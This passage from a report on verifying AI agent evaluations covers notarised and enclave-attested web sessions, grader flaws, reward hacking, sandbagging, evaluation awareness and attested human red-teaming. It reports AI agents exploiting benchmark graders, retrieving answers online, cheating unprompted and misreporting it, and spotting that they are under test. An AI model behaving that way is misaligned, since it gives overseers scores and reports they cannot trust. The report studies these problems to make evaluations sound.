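| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18×) | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

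Grigor and colleagues summarise these results as an overhead of about 1 to 20% for enclave proxies and 15 to 80% for the first notarised message. Their headline figure for notarised calls, "typically under 3×" the direct latency, matches the results at the start of a conversation. By the 32nd message, notarised calls take about 2 to 8 times as long as direct ones, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still under 3×. These later multiples are probably a little too high, because the direct times are for a single short message, and a direct call with 31 earlier messages in its input would take somewhat longer.

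The multiples vary so much because the models differ in speed. Notarisation added about the same number of seconds for all of them, 0.6 to 1.1 on the first message and 4.3 to 5.2 on the 32nd. The added time grows because every request to a chat service contains the whole conversation so far, so the notary and the harness have more data to process each time. A request for a web page contains only an address and a few settings, so the first-message figures are the better guide for small pages.

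The team also had to work around the setup time. Preparing one long session for six messages, the most it could hold, took about 9.8 seconds. Preparing a new session for each message while the previous one was still in progress cut the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages.

VeriTrade, a trading agent the team built as a case study, uses both methods. It gets cryptocurrency prices and prediction-market odds from public services through an enclave proxy, since these requests contain nothing secret. It gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 through notarised sessions, because those requests contain a secret access key and may contain a private prompt. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with notarisation and 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the enclave. Each trade comes with evidence from both methods that anyone can check. The notarised evidence shows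 which service answered, but not which model weights it used.

### Why large pages are a problem for notaries

The public notary that Grigor and colleagues tested allowed 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session. Their own notary allowed 64 KB in each direction, which was a setting of their installation, not a fixed limit of the protocol. According to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*, the project has since shut down the public notary, so an evaluator now has to run a notary or find someone who will.

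Suppose the ticket page, including scripts and images, totals 2 MB. At 64 KB per session, the harness needs about 32 sessions to fetch it. TLSNotary forecast that its 2025 version would upload about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 40 KB for each kilobyte received. If each request is 1 KB, the upload is about 38 MB per session and 1.2 GB for the page. If each of the 8,000 steps opened such a page, the evaluation would upload nearly 10 terabytes. One page would take almost two minutes if the sessions ran one after another at the fibre speed of 3.6 seconds each.

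A higher limit would greatly reduce the upload. By the same formula, a single session for the entire page would need only about 120 MB, because the fixed overhead would be incurred once. In practice, some splitting is unavoidable because a page consists of many files from several servers. Splitting a single large file is riskier, since the server has to support requests for part of a file and the file must not change between requests.

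The notary's signature covers the files that the servers send, but the model reads text or a screenshot that the browser makes from them. VET handles this for simple data services, such as price feeds, by publishing the hash of the program that extracts the answer, so a reader can run the program again. This is less reliable for a modern web page, because its scripts depend on the time, random numbers and further requests, so a second browser may produce different text. An enclave that contains both the browser and the proxy can sign the files and the resulting text together. For a browsing agent, this is probably a stronger reason to choose enclaves than the difference in speed.

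Notarised sessions also depend on the version of TLS. In June 2026, TLSNotary's *Introduction* listed support only for TLS 1.2, not the current version, 1.3. PSE's *TLSNotary*, the development lab's roadmap, showed work on 1.3 as paused in May. TLSNotary announced its first beta release on 14 November 2026. The restriction rarely matters today because nearly all websites still accept TLS 1.2, but TLSNotary could not notarise sessions with a site that dropped it. TLSNotary (2025) recounts that the original protocol stopped working when the web moved to TLS 1.2. The DECO paper describes how to adapt its handshake to version 1.3, so the obstacle is engineering work.

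### Responses that the server signs

If the railway company signed each page with a private key, anyone could check the signature at any time, without a notary or enclave. RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, defines how to do this. The server chooses which parts of a message to sign, such as the status code and a hash of the content, and adds the time and its signature.

The signature should also cover the request, which the standard allows. Otherwise the harness could request a ticket for Tuesday, when demand is low, and present the signed response as the result for Friday, the day the task specifies.

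If a website signed its responses, the reader would have to trust only the company that runs the site and its handling of the key. But getting websites to take part is difficult. Zhang and colleagues point out in the DECO paper that each site would bear the cost of the change and could decide which data to sign and which to withhold. One of their example applications lets customers prove that a shop charged them a discriminatory price, and a shop has little reason to sign evidence against itself. A company that sells search results to developers is more likely to agree, because the evaluator is a paying customer and can ask for signatures in the contract.

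### Tool servers that attest their own code

A signature shows which company sent a response but not which program produced it, so an operator could change an outside tool's software halfway through the 200 tasks without the signatures revealing it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Researchers have proposed two MCP extensions that add evidence about the tool server.

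*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, a protocol extension to defend against malicious servers. A certificate authority signs a list of what each server may do, for example provide files but not send prompts to the model. Every message carries an authentication code tied to the server's identity. The extension reduced the success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 test scenarios. The median delay was 2.4 to 8.3 milliseconds per message.

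AttestMCP is of limited use for attesting an evaluation. Its certificate names the server and its permissions but contains no hash of the code, although Forough and colleagues list it among the defences based on secure hardware. Its authentication codes also rely on a key that client and server share, so the harness could have written the message itself, as with TLS. Replacing the codes with ordinary digital signatures would solve this second problem.

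Before a sensitive call, a verifier in *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines evidence about the program that will handle it. The client then gets a "lease", a short-lived permission for one operation by that program. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease just before the tool runs. The rules can also require a receipt that links the request, the verifier's finding and a hash of the result. An evaluator could attach these receipts to the transcript.

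The check has to take place right before each call. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the gate caught every software change made between check and call when it accepted only evidence less than 50 milliseconds old. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it caught 60%, and with five seconds it caught none. The percentages depend on the delays built into the attacks, but they show why an attestation from the start of an evaluation is weak evidence of what software is running at step 7,000.

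The whole procedure raised the 95th-percentile delay for normal calls from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds, which would add about 25 seconds over 8,000 calls. But the experiments mostly used simulated attestation, and real hardware, such as the Nitro enclave in Jin and colleagues' guardrail test, takes longer.

ACLE-MCP requires the reader to trust the verifier, the service that issues the leases, and the gate, which the tool's provider or its hosting platform controls. The provider must also be unable to bypass the gate. Even then, a receipt covers the program but not necessarily its data. For example, a search company could run the approved software on an index from which it has removed certain pages.

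| Method | Whom the reader must trust, besides the website or tool provider | What the provider must change |
|---|---|---|
| Notary with shared keys | The notary | Nothing |
| Notary as relay | The notary and its network connection | Nothing |
| Enclave proxy | The chip maker and the proxy's code | Nothing |
| Signed response | Nobody | Has to sign its responses |
| ACLE-MCP | The verifier, the lease issuer and the gate | Has to install the gate and supply evidence |

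The methods that need no change by the provider also rely on the certificate authorities that vouch for domain names.

### What an authentic page leaves open

An authentic page can be wrong. The railway site may show a fare that is no longer available, and a search engine may return a page full of errors. Such errors are acceptable in many evaluations because coping with unreliable sources is part of the task. The evidence shows what information the agent received, which a reader needs to know to judge its actions.

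Collusion is more serious because it produces evidence that looks perfect. A website can recognise the evaluator's test account or network address and serve an easier version of the page. The developer can also register a domain, obtain a genuine certificate and put the answers there. Publishing a list of every domain the agent visited would expose the cruder cases. Some evaluations have an obvious conflict of interest, such as when Google tests a Gemini agent that uses Google Search. An independent party can request the same pages from another address at about the same time and compare them, but honest sites also show different visitors different prices, so a mismatch is weak evidence of collusion.

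A dishonest harness can also reuse an old response. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET does not prevent this and suggest adding timestamps or random numbers from a public source. The hash chain for transcripts can also expose reuse. Before step 17, the harness sends the notary the current chain value *c*₁₆, and the notary signs it together with the commitments to the page, so an older session would contain the wrong value.

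The harness can still repeat a search ten times and keep only the most favorable response. The notary can guard against this by numbering the sessions and signing the total at the end. A reader would then see that the harness opened ten sessions but used only one. The notary can count sessions without knowing which sites they connected to.

The signed copy remains valid after the live page changes or disappears, so the reader can see what the agent saw. However, the reader can't follow a link the agent ignored or look up whether the fare was typical. To check the signature, the reader needs the notary's public key and a reason to believe it belonged to the notary. Since notaries can close, as the public TLSNotary server did, the evaluator should publish the key in a transparency log before the run.

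The same methods can provide evidence about what the agent achieved. After a booking task, the evaluator can log in to the test account and notarise the page that lists its reservations, although this page comes from the company's website, not directly from its database.

### Archived snapshots

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by recording the websites in advance and letting the agent browse the copies. A single hash covers every page, and the copies can run inside the measured sandbox. All agents get the same pages, nobody can insert a new response during the run, and a reader can repeat the test years later. If the evaluator notarises the pages while recording them, readers also have evidence that the copies are genuine. Each page needs only one notarised download, however many agents later take the test.

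An agent tested on a recording can visit only the pages that someone thought to save, not the live web. For a railway with 100 stations and tickets on sale for 60 days, the search form alone can lead to 100 × 99 × 60 = 594,000 different results. At 2 MB each, they would take up about 1.2 terabytes, not counting the pages for choosing a seat or using the basket. An agent that tries an unusual but sensible route will run into missing pages, so the test favours agents that browse the way the evaluator expected. To make the forms and the basket work, the evaluator has to write software that imitates the site, which turns the archive into a simulation.

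Snapshots also get old. A model trained after the recording may have seen the pages, or may detect from old dates that it is being tested. A snapshot is still usually the better choice for reading tasks, such as finding a fact in a set of documents, because these drawbacks are small. But it leaves out much of what the evaluator wanted to measure in a task like buying a train ticket, where the difficulty comes from changing prices and interactive forms.

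An evaluator can also run the agent on the live web and save every authenticated response. The archive then holds exactly the pages the agent saw, which is enough to check the model by replay. It isn't enough to test a second agent, which would soon request a page that the first never opened.

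## What can be wrong with the score of an authentic run?

Suppose the evaluator of the browsing agent has a valid signature for every model step, web page and tool response, and for the grader's final calculation. One task is to find a train ticket under €50 for a given date, but the grading script checks only the price, so an agent that puts a ticket for the wrong day in the basket passes. The score is authentic because the declared procedure produced it, but it isn't valid, since that procedure doesn't measure whether the agent can do the task.

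Attestation shows only that the declared procedure ran. A flawed procedure produces signatures as valid as those from a sound one, so a reader needs other evidence that the score means what the evaluator claims.

Flawed tasks are common even in benchmarks that developers rely on. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents add features to existing software and hidden tests check the result. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, so they reject correct work and the score understates ability. Others check too little and accept unfinished work. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark but has retracted that advice.

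The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound one gives a score of only 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

### Full marks for no work

An agent can also exploit the test itself through reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for ways to do this. BenchJack first maps the places where the grader handles material that the tested agent controls. It then checks the benchmark's design against eight classes of flaw drawn from past incidents. Finally, it builds a working exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only information and actions available to a tested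 agent.

Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular agent benchmarks, whose tasks include programming, web browsing and using desktop software. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, whose tasks vary more, it still scored on most of them.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a major flaw |
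|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs material that the agent controls | 2 |
| Manipulable AI judge | The agent's text can influence a model that scores it | 0 |
| Weak string matching | Keywords are enough for a pass | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Something easier than the task earns full marks | 1 |
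| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | 0 |

Four of the benchmarks had two major flaws each. Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can make the whole score meaningless.

BenchJack shows what a determined agent could do but doesn't measure how often agents do it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it in some cybersecurity evaluations without being prompted to. The models' answers to later questions about the cheating were unreliable, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

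Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero within three rounds on WebArena and OSWorld. Benchmarks with riskier designs, such as those that run the agent and the grader in the same process, need a redesign. Putting the agent and grader in separate compartments would remove that weakness.

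### Correct answers that the agent looked up

An agent may submit a correct solution that someone else wrote. Many coding benchmarks use problems that programmers have already solved in public projects, so the original solution is often online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and sells its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's stored history. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent retrieved the solution rather than working it out.

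Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 100 passes. About 400 of its roughly 637 original passes (63%) had used a retrieved fix, so it could probably have solved roughly three quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the lost passes may also have depended on legitimate help, such as online documentation.

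Cursor had a commercial interest in the result, since it competes with Anthropic and promotes its own benchmark, built from private code. But its own model, Composer 2.5, lost even more than Opus 4.8, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the audit is hard to dismiss as an attack on a rival. The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Attempts became more frequent when the instructions told the model to work without stopping, and Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a correction that removed later history from a related benchmark.

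Attestation would not have prevented any of this, because the page with the fix really came from the website and the model did write the submitted code. But an authenticated record of every page the agent opened would let outsiders repeat the audit without relying on the developer's log. The measured configuration would also show whether a score came from the open or the restricted set-up.

Whether looking something up counts as cheating depends on the task. Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the material around it, and a browsing agent is supposed to search the web. Network rules alone are therefore not enough to separate cheating from legitimate lookups.

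### Evidence that a transcript leaves out

A transcript usually doesn't show which hidden files the agent could reach, how the host computer assembled the grader's input, or where the reported score came from. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects this evidence from the infrastructure that runs the test.

BenchShield divides an evaluation into six stages: set-up, the agent's work, the handover of the result, grading, collection of the score, and release of logs and feedback. Before a run, it traces every route by which the agent could influence its score or see protected information. During the run, software on the host records each event in which information or control passes between stages. When an event needs interpretation, for example to decide whether a downloaded file contained the answers, separate AI auditors examine the evidence. They can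 add labels but can't change the recorded events.

The record has to cover the whole run because reward hacking tends to start late, and a check of the initial files and the final answer could miss it. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through and the median first success came at 76%.

A vulnerable task can also contain honest runs. On one data-matching task, one agent developed a method from the data provided, while another found the hidden answers in a public repository and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks. BenchShield therefore separates the weakness of a task from the conduct of an agent, and gives one of four verdicts:

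- **Checked:** the required evidence is there, and the run passed the structural checks.
- **VectorExposed:** the task offers a possible shortcut, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation:** the agent attempted or used a forbidden route.
- **Inconclusive:** evidence is missing or contradictory, or BenchShield doesn't support the set-up.

Zheng and colleagues tested the verdicts on 144 runs, which included reference solutions, honest attempts at vulnerable tasks and replays of known exploits.

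| Type of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, safe task | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run, vulnerable task | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a definite verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121 of them (96%). Counting inconclusive cases as failures would lower its accuracy to 84%. No exploit received a Checked verdict, which is the most important result for readers relying on that label.

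A detector that saw only the task, the transcript and the benchmark's result was right 36% of the time. This comparison favours BenchShield, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks that can't be judged without evidence from the run's infrastructure. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks. The exploits were also replays, so the test is weak evidence of how BenchShield would perform against an agent that knows about it and tries to avoid it.

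Reaching a verdict on the recorded events takes less than two minutes and needs no AI model. The full procedure, which includes the AI auditors, costs $5 to $10 per run, or $1,000 to $2,000 for the 200 browsing tasks. An evaluator would first have to convert the tasks to the format of BenchFlow, the software that BenchShield extends.

BenchShield defends against the agent and relies on the host computer being trustworthy. Attestation complements it by guarding mainly against whoever operates the host. An evaluator could put BenchShield's recorder in the measured gateway between the agent and everything else. This would also improve its record of the agent's actions, because the current version reconstructs actions inside the sandbox from the agent's reported tool calls and can miss some network traffic. Rein (2026) argues more generally in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that evaluators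 should treat an agent's transcript and reasoning as untrusted input, and the systems that record them as critical to security.

### What isolation cannot fix

Zheng and colleagues also examined how many shortcuts six standard isolation measures would have removed. The most effective measure, a separate environment for the grader, removed the shortcuts from 82–95% of the affected tasks for the first four rules in the table.

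| Rule | Effect of a separate grading environment |
|---|---|
| Protected information stays hidden from the agent | Removes most shortcuts |
| The agent can't change anything that belongs to the grader | Removes most shortcuts |
| Only declared files reach the grader | Removes most shortcuts |
| The score comes from the grader | Removes most shortcuts |
| Nothing improper leaks between runs or through feedback | Some effect |
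| A crash or time-out never counts as a pass | None |
| An accepted result means what the benchmark intends | None |

No other isolation measure affected the last two rules either, because they concern how the grader interprets a result, not who can reach it. For instance, the browsing grader might treat a basket page that fails to load as a completed task, even in a sealed enclave. The ticket for the wrong date breaks the final rule, since the agent submits it by the permitted route and the grader works as written.

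Blocking the network removed only 2% of the shortcuts in the BenchShield study, although it was half of Cursor's remedy. Most exploits in BenchShield's collection used something on the local machine, whereas Cursor tested problems with solutions on public websites. Evaluators therefore have to choose isolation measures based on where the answers to their own tasks might be, not from a general ranking.

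Zheng and colleagues also report that 314 of the 456 runs they adjudicated (69%) contained reward hacking, and cite this as confirmation of the scale of the problem. They selected those 456 from more than 31,000 runs, keeping only runs with complete records, and the collection includes exploits that people had deliberately elicited. It contains 55 of the 23,648 runs available for SkillsBench and 18 of the 7,834 for ClawsBench. The 69% therefore describes a collection assembled to study reward hacking, and doesn't measure how often agents do it. The 314 cases are about 1% of the original pool, but that isn't the true rate either, because the researchers did not adjudicate the remaining runs.

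### How many passes deserve belief?

A study of public and newly recorded runs gives a better idea of how ordinary scores hold up. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, apply four checks to each recorded result:

1. **Re-grading:** they run the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output and compare the results.
2. **Provenance:** they look for the source of each answer value in the commands the agent ran and the material it read. A correct value with no source may be a fabrication.
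3. **Completion claim:** they compare the agent's final message with the re-graded outcome.
4. **Repetition:** they run the agent five times and see whether the result stays in the same band, such as pass or fail.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, five models had 84 recorded passes on the tasks the team repeated, and only 19 of these (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared them. The Terminal-Bench results ranged from 2 of 19 passes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 27 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5.

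A pass that fails one of these checks isn't necessarily false. On Terminal-Bench, the most common problem was that passes didn't repeat reliably. Of the 180 passes, 68 changed to a failure in at least one of the five runs, though the agent did pass the recorded run. Looking only at recorded passes selects for lucky runs, and there are also unlucky runs among the failures. On Agents' Last Exam, the lucky and unlucky runs nearly cancelled out, and repeating the tasks changed the average score very little. Instability therefore casts more doubt on whether an agent can do a particular task than on its overall score.

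Answers without a source are a more serious problem, because they change what the score measures. In the recorded passes from Agents' Last Exam, the provenance check found such answers in 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. The check can also miss them. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in clean runs, it flagged 36 of 38 that had no source in the transcript, but only 2 of 45 where the agent's own code had written the value.

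Some of the strictness comes from the counting rules. For example, a pass fails if nobody can run its grader offline, even when nothing else suggests a problem. Leaving out those passes raises the share on Agents' Last Exam from 22.6% to 25.7%.

### Which of these checks could run under attestation?

Re-grading is the easiest to attest, because a measured grader can load the hashed disk from the end of the task, run the published script and sign the result. On Agents' Last Exam, running a grader five times on the same output always gave the same verdict, but between 2 and 9 recorded passes per model became failures on re-grading. If a measured grader had produced the original scores from a hashed disk, readers could at least rule out that someone altered the score or the output in between.

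Parts of the provenance and completion checks are also fixed programs, which search the transcript for a value or a claim of success. BenchShield's verdict on recorded events similarly depends only on a sealed bundle of evidence. An enclave could run these programs on a confidential transcript and publish a signed verdict. Readers then wouldn't need to see the transcript, but they would still need to know that it was authentic.

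Both studies use AI models for the harder judgements. An enclave can bind such a judgement to the judge's weights, instructions and input, which stops an evaluator from switching to a more lenient judge, but it can't show that the judgement is right. On the evidence so far, much of the checking doesn't need a judge. Re-grading and repetition alone reduced the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam to 34, and the 180 on Terminal-Bench to 90. Sediqin and colleagues describe these two checks as deterministic, although a model first classifies the tests inside each grader.

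Repeating a run is simple to attest but expensive. Five runs of the browsing evaluation would take 40,000 model steps, and proving them with Sable would cost about $2,500, compared with $500 for one run.

The wrong-day ticket would pass all four checks. The grader would accept it again, the price came from a real page, the agent's report of success would match the re-graded result, and the agent might make the same mistake five times. To find the error, someone has to compare the grading script with the task.

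*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates part of that comparison. One AI model lists the requirements using only the task description and basic information about the starting state, without seeing the agent's account of its work. For the train ticket, the list should include the date. Other models propose tests, run them on the final state of the environment and review the results. The system then issues a certificate with replayable evidence and a hash for each recorded tool call. The certificate marks the final outcome as unverified if only the transcript supports it.

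Sun and colleagues tried this on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks that had both passing and failing attempts. Their system ranked a passing attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 of them. A method that used the same AI model but scored only the transcripts did so on 24. Sun and colleagues state that their system is not an end-to-end proof, because its models still have to interpret the task and review the evidence. An attested certificate would have the same limit.

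### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In a test of dangerous abilities, it could deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a safety test, it could avoid harmful actions that it would take in normal use. Either behaviour would make the model look safer than it is.

It is difficult to keep a model from discovering that it is being tested. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no access to outside networks and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. The agent identified the institute, inferred an employee's full name, reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The researchers removed clues after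 each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. Removing every detail might not help, since an unusually empty environment is itself a clue. Because the agent was instructed to look, the experiment doesn't show how often agents investigate on their own.

Models can also suspect a test without any such instruction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, where readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

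The effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

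The bias can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was about changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added sentence described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark.

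An evaluator therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming every safety score is too favourable. Reading the model's reasoning for suspicion helps only if the model writes the suspicion down. Apollo Research (2026) expects this check to become less reliable, since more capable models should be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release testing that several properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

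Attestation can't fix the problem, because the committed model did receive the recorded input and produce the recorded output. If the input contained signs of a test, the model's reaction to them is part of the authentic run, and a replay would reproduce it. A signature on that run can't show what the same model would do with an input that lacked those signs, which is what a reader wants to know.

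Attestation could even add clues. For instance, an agent that inspects the browser's certificates can tell that a gateway is decrypting its traffic. An evaluator can make such clues less conspicuous, perhaps by using neutral names, but AISI's experience with OpenClaw suggests that some will remain.

Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, deals with the problem more directly. Attestation can show that the same weights and agent software handled both. Companies can rarely publish their customers' conversations, but an attested enclave could process the private records and release only the two success rates, so that outsiders could compare them. Someone would still have to judge whether the situations from real use are similar enough to those in the test.

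## What can be attested when the testers are people?

In human red-teaming, the testers invent their inputs as they go. Suppose ten people spend two weeks trying to make the browsing agent send a customer's saved card details to a fake shop, and the evaluator reports that they all failed. Cryptography can link each conversation to the model, but it can't measure how skilled the testers were or how hard they tried.

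### How companies and governments test today

Most published exercises look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests without being redesigned for each one. The testers come from government institutes, private red-teaming organisations and bounty programmes. AISI says its staff include experts in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems.

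Testers often get more access than a real attacker would have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an endpoint that behaved like the product but also showed testers the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels for each message. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a later round of private testing.

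| Exercise | Testers | Extra access | Time disclosed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, private | Four organisations | Monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | Over a month, from 3 June 2026 | Unspecified findings, all mitigated before launch |
| GPT-5.6, government | AISI | Monitor's reasoning, classifier labels, exact policy wording | Several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
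| GPT-6 Astra, private | Four organisations | Feedback on which safeguard blocked a message | None | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, government | CAISI and AISI | Unprotected models, design documents, classifier scores | None | Several kinds of flaw, including universal jailbreaks |

None of these accounts gives the number of testers, their working hours or the number of attempts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI does report that its automated search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours.

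An outsider can check only a few facts:

- **Participation.** AISI has publicly acknowledged its work with both companies. OpenAI's account doesn't name the private organisations, so nobody can ask them.
- **Dates.** OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July, 36 days after testing began, which is consistent with "over a month".
- **Present behaviour.** Anyone can try to jailbreak the model on sale, but it may no longer be the system that the testers attacked.

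The last point matters because OpenAI kept improving its safeguards in response to the findings. A jailbreak from mid-June was therefore found in a different system from the one launched in July, even if the weights were the same.

### Binding a session to the model and the tester

An evaluator could make much more of this checkable. For the browsing agent, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Before the first session, the evaluator commits to the testers' instructions, the criteria for success, and the planned number of testers and hours. The developer commits to the weights and the safeguards.
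2. Each tester logs in with a hardware key that the evaluator has tied to one person through an identity check.
3. The tester reaches the agent only through the measured gateway, which keeps a hash-chained, time-stamped log and records the version of the safeguards in use.
4. When the session ends, the tester signs the log's final value and a short finding, such as "card details sent at message 31" or "no success".
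5. After the last session, the evaluator publishes the number of sessions opened, including any that testers abandoned.

Fixing the criteria in advance prevents the developer from changing the threshold after seeing the results. In the Astra tests, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and then how much it weakened the model's abilities. A company that could adjust those limits afterward could exclude a borderline jailbreak and report "no qualifying jailbreaks".

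Most of the parts already exist. Hardware keys and digital signatures are ordinary products, and the Gemini pilot showed that an enclave can run a commercial model. OpenAI's private testers work through a testing interface, and the company asks them for complete records of their attacks so that it can reproduce the findings. But OpenAI runs that interface, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes an attested gateway, publicly committed criteria, or findings signed by individual testers.

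The identity check makes testers accountable and shows that ten keys belong to ten different people. The evaluator can inspect passports for a small team, but this is harder in an open programme with hundreds of strangers, some of whom may want to stay anonymous.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that an issuer, such as a government, give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to an online service that they are a person, under a pseudonym that only that service sees. The issuer can't trace what the holder does, and services can't link the holder's pseudonyms. An evaluator could use these credentials to count its testers without learning their names.

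Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, reviews how much of this is available:

| Piece | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iris scans by the company World | In use, with about 18 million people verified by its own count |
| EU wallets with a government-issued digital identity | Due by December 2026 |
| Anonymous tokens for websites | In use, but no issuer checks that the holder is a person |
| Proof of holding an identity without showing it | Specified, but not enabled in the EU's reference app |
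| One pseudonym per person at each service | A requirement for the long term, which current wallets don't enforce |

The last gap matters most for counting testers. Under the current design, a wallet's owner can hold several pseudonyms at the same service, or delete one and get another, so one tester could appear as five. A person may also qualify for credentials from several issuers.

Even a perfect credential doesn't show who is typing. Porcelli notes that his system can't distinguish a credential's holder from a program the holder has authorised, or from a stranger who has rented the credential. On Idena, an earlier network that verified people through tests taken at the same time, participants rented out their keys. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.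 If it matters who does the testing, supervising the testers in a room provides better evidence than adding another credential.

### What a signed session leaves out

Suppose the ten testers sign a log of 300 attempts against the browsing agent. They may have worked hard or just pasted small variations of the same message. An expert who reads the log could probably tell the difference, but most readers will see only the total.

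An evaluator can get some evidence of the testers' skill by planting weaknesses. For example, it could secretly switch off one safeguard in some sessions, commit to the list beforehand, and count how many the testers find. Testers who find eight out of ten clearly have some skill, but with so few trials their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The planted weaknesses will also resemble known ones, whereas the most dangerous may be new.

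The gateway receives each message but no information about how the tester came up with it. OpenAI says its private testers combine human expertise with automated methods, and Anthropic reports that government testers built a system that improves attacks automatically. Much "human" red-teaming is therefore done by people with powerful tools. This is fine if the aim is to find flaws, but it is misleading to report the results as what unaided people can do.

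Testers can also work outside the log. They might practise on an older public model, so a jailbreak that took two hours in the log might have taken two weeks in total. Someone who finds a flaw might keep quiet and use it later. If the model is unreleased and outsiders can reach it only through the gateway, they can't practise on that exact model without being logged, but the developer's own staff may be able to.

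A dishonest developer could also choose which exercises to publish. If it hires five teams that each have a 50% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one team finds nothing is 97%, and the developer can report only that team's result. Registering exercises in a transparency log before they start would expose any that never produced a report, but not those the developer never registered.

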